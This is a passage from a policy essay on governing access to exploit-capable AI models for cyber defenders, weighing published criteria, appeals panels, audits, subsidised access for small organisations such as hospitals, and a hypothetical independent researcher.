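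*Sovereign by necessity* (2026) asks AI companies to preserve access for allied countries' cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders even when they restrict everyone else. The companies could do this when they impose the restrictions themselves, but they can't guarantee access against an order from their own government like the one Anthropic received in June. A reliable promise to allies would also have to come from the US government.

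AI companies could capture the agency if it relied on them for technical advice, because it might then hesitate to overrule them about a customer. *Tech Policy Press' The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that CAISI's evaluations, however rigorous, aren't independent of industry influence, and notes that CAISI tests models under agreements with the companies that make them. Intelligence services could also influence the agency, for example by opposing access for researchers likely to find flaws the services were using.

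### Published criteria, appeals and audits

AI companies could keep deciding who gets access but follow public rules and let outsiders check the results. In an essay for Aspen Digital, four employees of the cable company Comcast call this "Responsible Advanced Access". They compare it to the rules for reporting software flaws. At first, some researchers published flaws immediately, some companies denied that flaws existed, and researchers risked being treated as criminals for reporting them. From the late 1980s, coordinating organisations and later international standards made the process predictable, with public rules for reporting flaws that could themselves stay secret.

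The Comcast paper calls for public answers to five questions: who is eligible, what members must do, in what order access expands, who coordinates the process, and who sets and enforces the rules. Publishing the answers would let applicants plan and make it harder for a company to change its standards for a favoured customer.

But public rules can still be narrow. The essay would focus eligibility on organisations whose disruption would have serious national consequences, or whose technology is especially well placed to produce useful findings. Comcast, which runs a large communications network, would do well under these criteria, while a bug bounty hunter would struggle to meet either. BSA similarly wants the "most capable and impactful" defenders to get access first. Publishing the criteria would let independent researchers see and contest a rule that excludes them, but it wouldn't give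 them access.

Hurel asks what recourse there is for people "on the wrong side of the line", but doesn't design an appeals body. A plausible design would be a small panel, funded by a levy on all the AI companies so that no single company controlled its budget. The companies would still make the first decision, in as little as two days for lower tiers, and the panel would hear only appeals against refusals. If 10,000 people applied, the companies refused 10% and a fifth of those refused appealed, the panel would have 200 cases. It could reasonably decide each within two weeks.

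If the panel forced a company to admit someone who then attacked a hospital, the company would object to taking the blame. The panel could instead order a new decision by a different reviewer and require written reasons. This weaker remedy would keep responsibility with the company that monitors the user. Researchers also face legal risks, and CyberScoop reports that HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, is trying to get companies to protect people who test AI systems in good faith. That protection is for research on flaws in AI, so companies would have to extend it to people who use AI to look for flaws in other software.

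Audits could find problems that no single applicant can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside experts use confidential information to verify AI companies' safety and security claims. Its four levels of assurance range from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. The paper isn't about admissions, but auditors with this access could test whether money affects who is admitted. They could take several hundred past applications, hide each applicant's name and spending, and ask new reviewers to decide again. If the company had admitted 80% of its large customers and 60% of other applicants, but the new reviewers admitted 70% of each group, that would be good evidence that the company had favoured large customers.

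An auditor that depends on a company for its income may not examine that company closely. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that inspects the firms auditing US public companies. Undue influence can also come from governments. Hurel argues that without a shared standard, officials can pressure each AI company separately. Common rules would give a company a better basis for resisting that pressure, though they wouldn't remove it.

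This design could work in every country where a company sells its models, although the panel couldn't overrule an export ban. Standards bodies are slow, so Hurel suggests agreeing on minimum disclosures first and formal standards later. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish their refusal rates before any such agreement. The Justice Department review that Singh proposes would be a separate check on competition problems among companies that share a model.

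### Paying for small defenders' access

Ee and Kraprayoon propose using public and private money to help organisations that can't make use of a model on their own. This funding doesn't replace the gatekeeper, because a clinic that Anthropic turns away can't use a government voucher for Mythos. If a nonprofit or security firm already has access, a funder can avoid this problem by paying it to do the work and deliver the results.

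One full-time engineer could finish the hospital's 120 hours of checking in three weeks, instead of the 24 weeks the technician would need, and then move on to another hospital. The hospital would need no credentials because it would never control the model. The engineer's employer would normally be responsible for mistakes under its contract, and the AI company could hold the employer to the usual rules against misuse.

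The hospital would also have to fix what it finds, and according to the Comcast paper, finding flaws faster means paying for repairs sooner. A grant that covered only tokens could leave a hospital with a long list of problems and no money to fix them. The whole grant would also go to an AI company, which would have a reason to lobby for more. Paying for confirmed repairs would be safer, though the funder would need someone to check them.

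Governments are usually slow to set up new grants, so adding money to existing programmes would be quicker. Governments also prefer to help their own citizens. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that allied countries need engineers and suitable tools as well as access, but they don't settle how much one country's taxpayers should spend on another's hospitals. Among private funders, banks would probably pay first to repair software that banks use, which would help many other people but might leave out a program used only by rural clinics.

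### The same researcher under two designs

A hypothetical 23-year-old works in a shop and has spent two years practising on deliberately vulnerable machines. This person has no employer in security, no certificates and no published findings, and now wants access to a model that will develop exploits. This example assumes that both designs below let individuals apply for access.

Suppose the company publishes its criteria and allows appeals, and it requires applicants to have been publicly credited with finding at least one vulnerability. It refuses the researcher's application after two days and says why. The researcher appeals, and two weeks later the panel finds that the company applied its rule correctly. An audit might persuade the company to change the rule, but not in time to help the researcher this year. The researcher at least knows what is missing, and can spend the next few months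 using an open-weight model to look for a vulnerability. The appeal would have been more useful to an applicant whose credited vulnerability the company had overlooked.

An accreditation body could gather its own evidence instead of asking the researcher to supply it. It could set a practical exam on an isolated network, with some machines marked as forbidden. Examiners would see whether the researcher could break in and whether they stayed within the permitted targets. Passing wouldn't prove good intentions, since someone with bad intentions could still follow the rules during an exam. The body could therefore require six months in a supervised lab before issuing a full credential that every company accepts. The researcher would have access to a strong model there within weeks, and would build a record by using it.

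This works only if the body offers such an exam. If it required a professional charter like the one in the British draft, the researcher would be worse off than under the company's rules, because there might be no other company to apply to.
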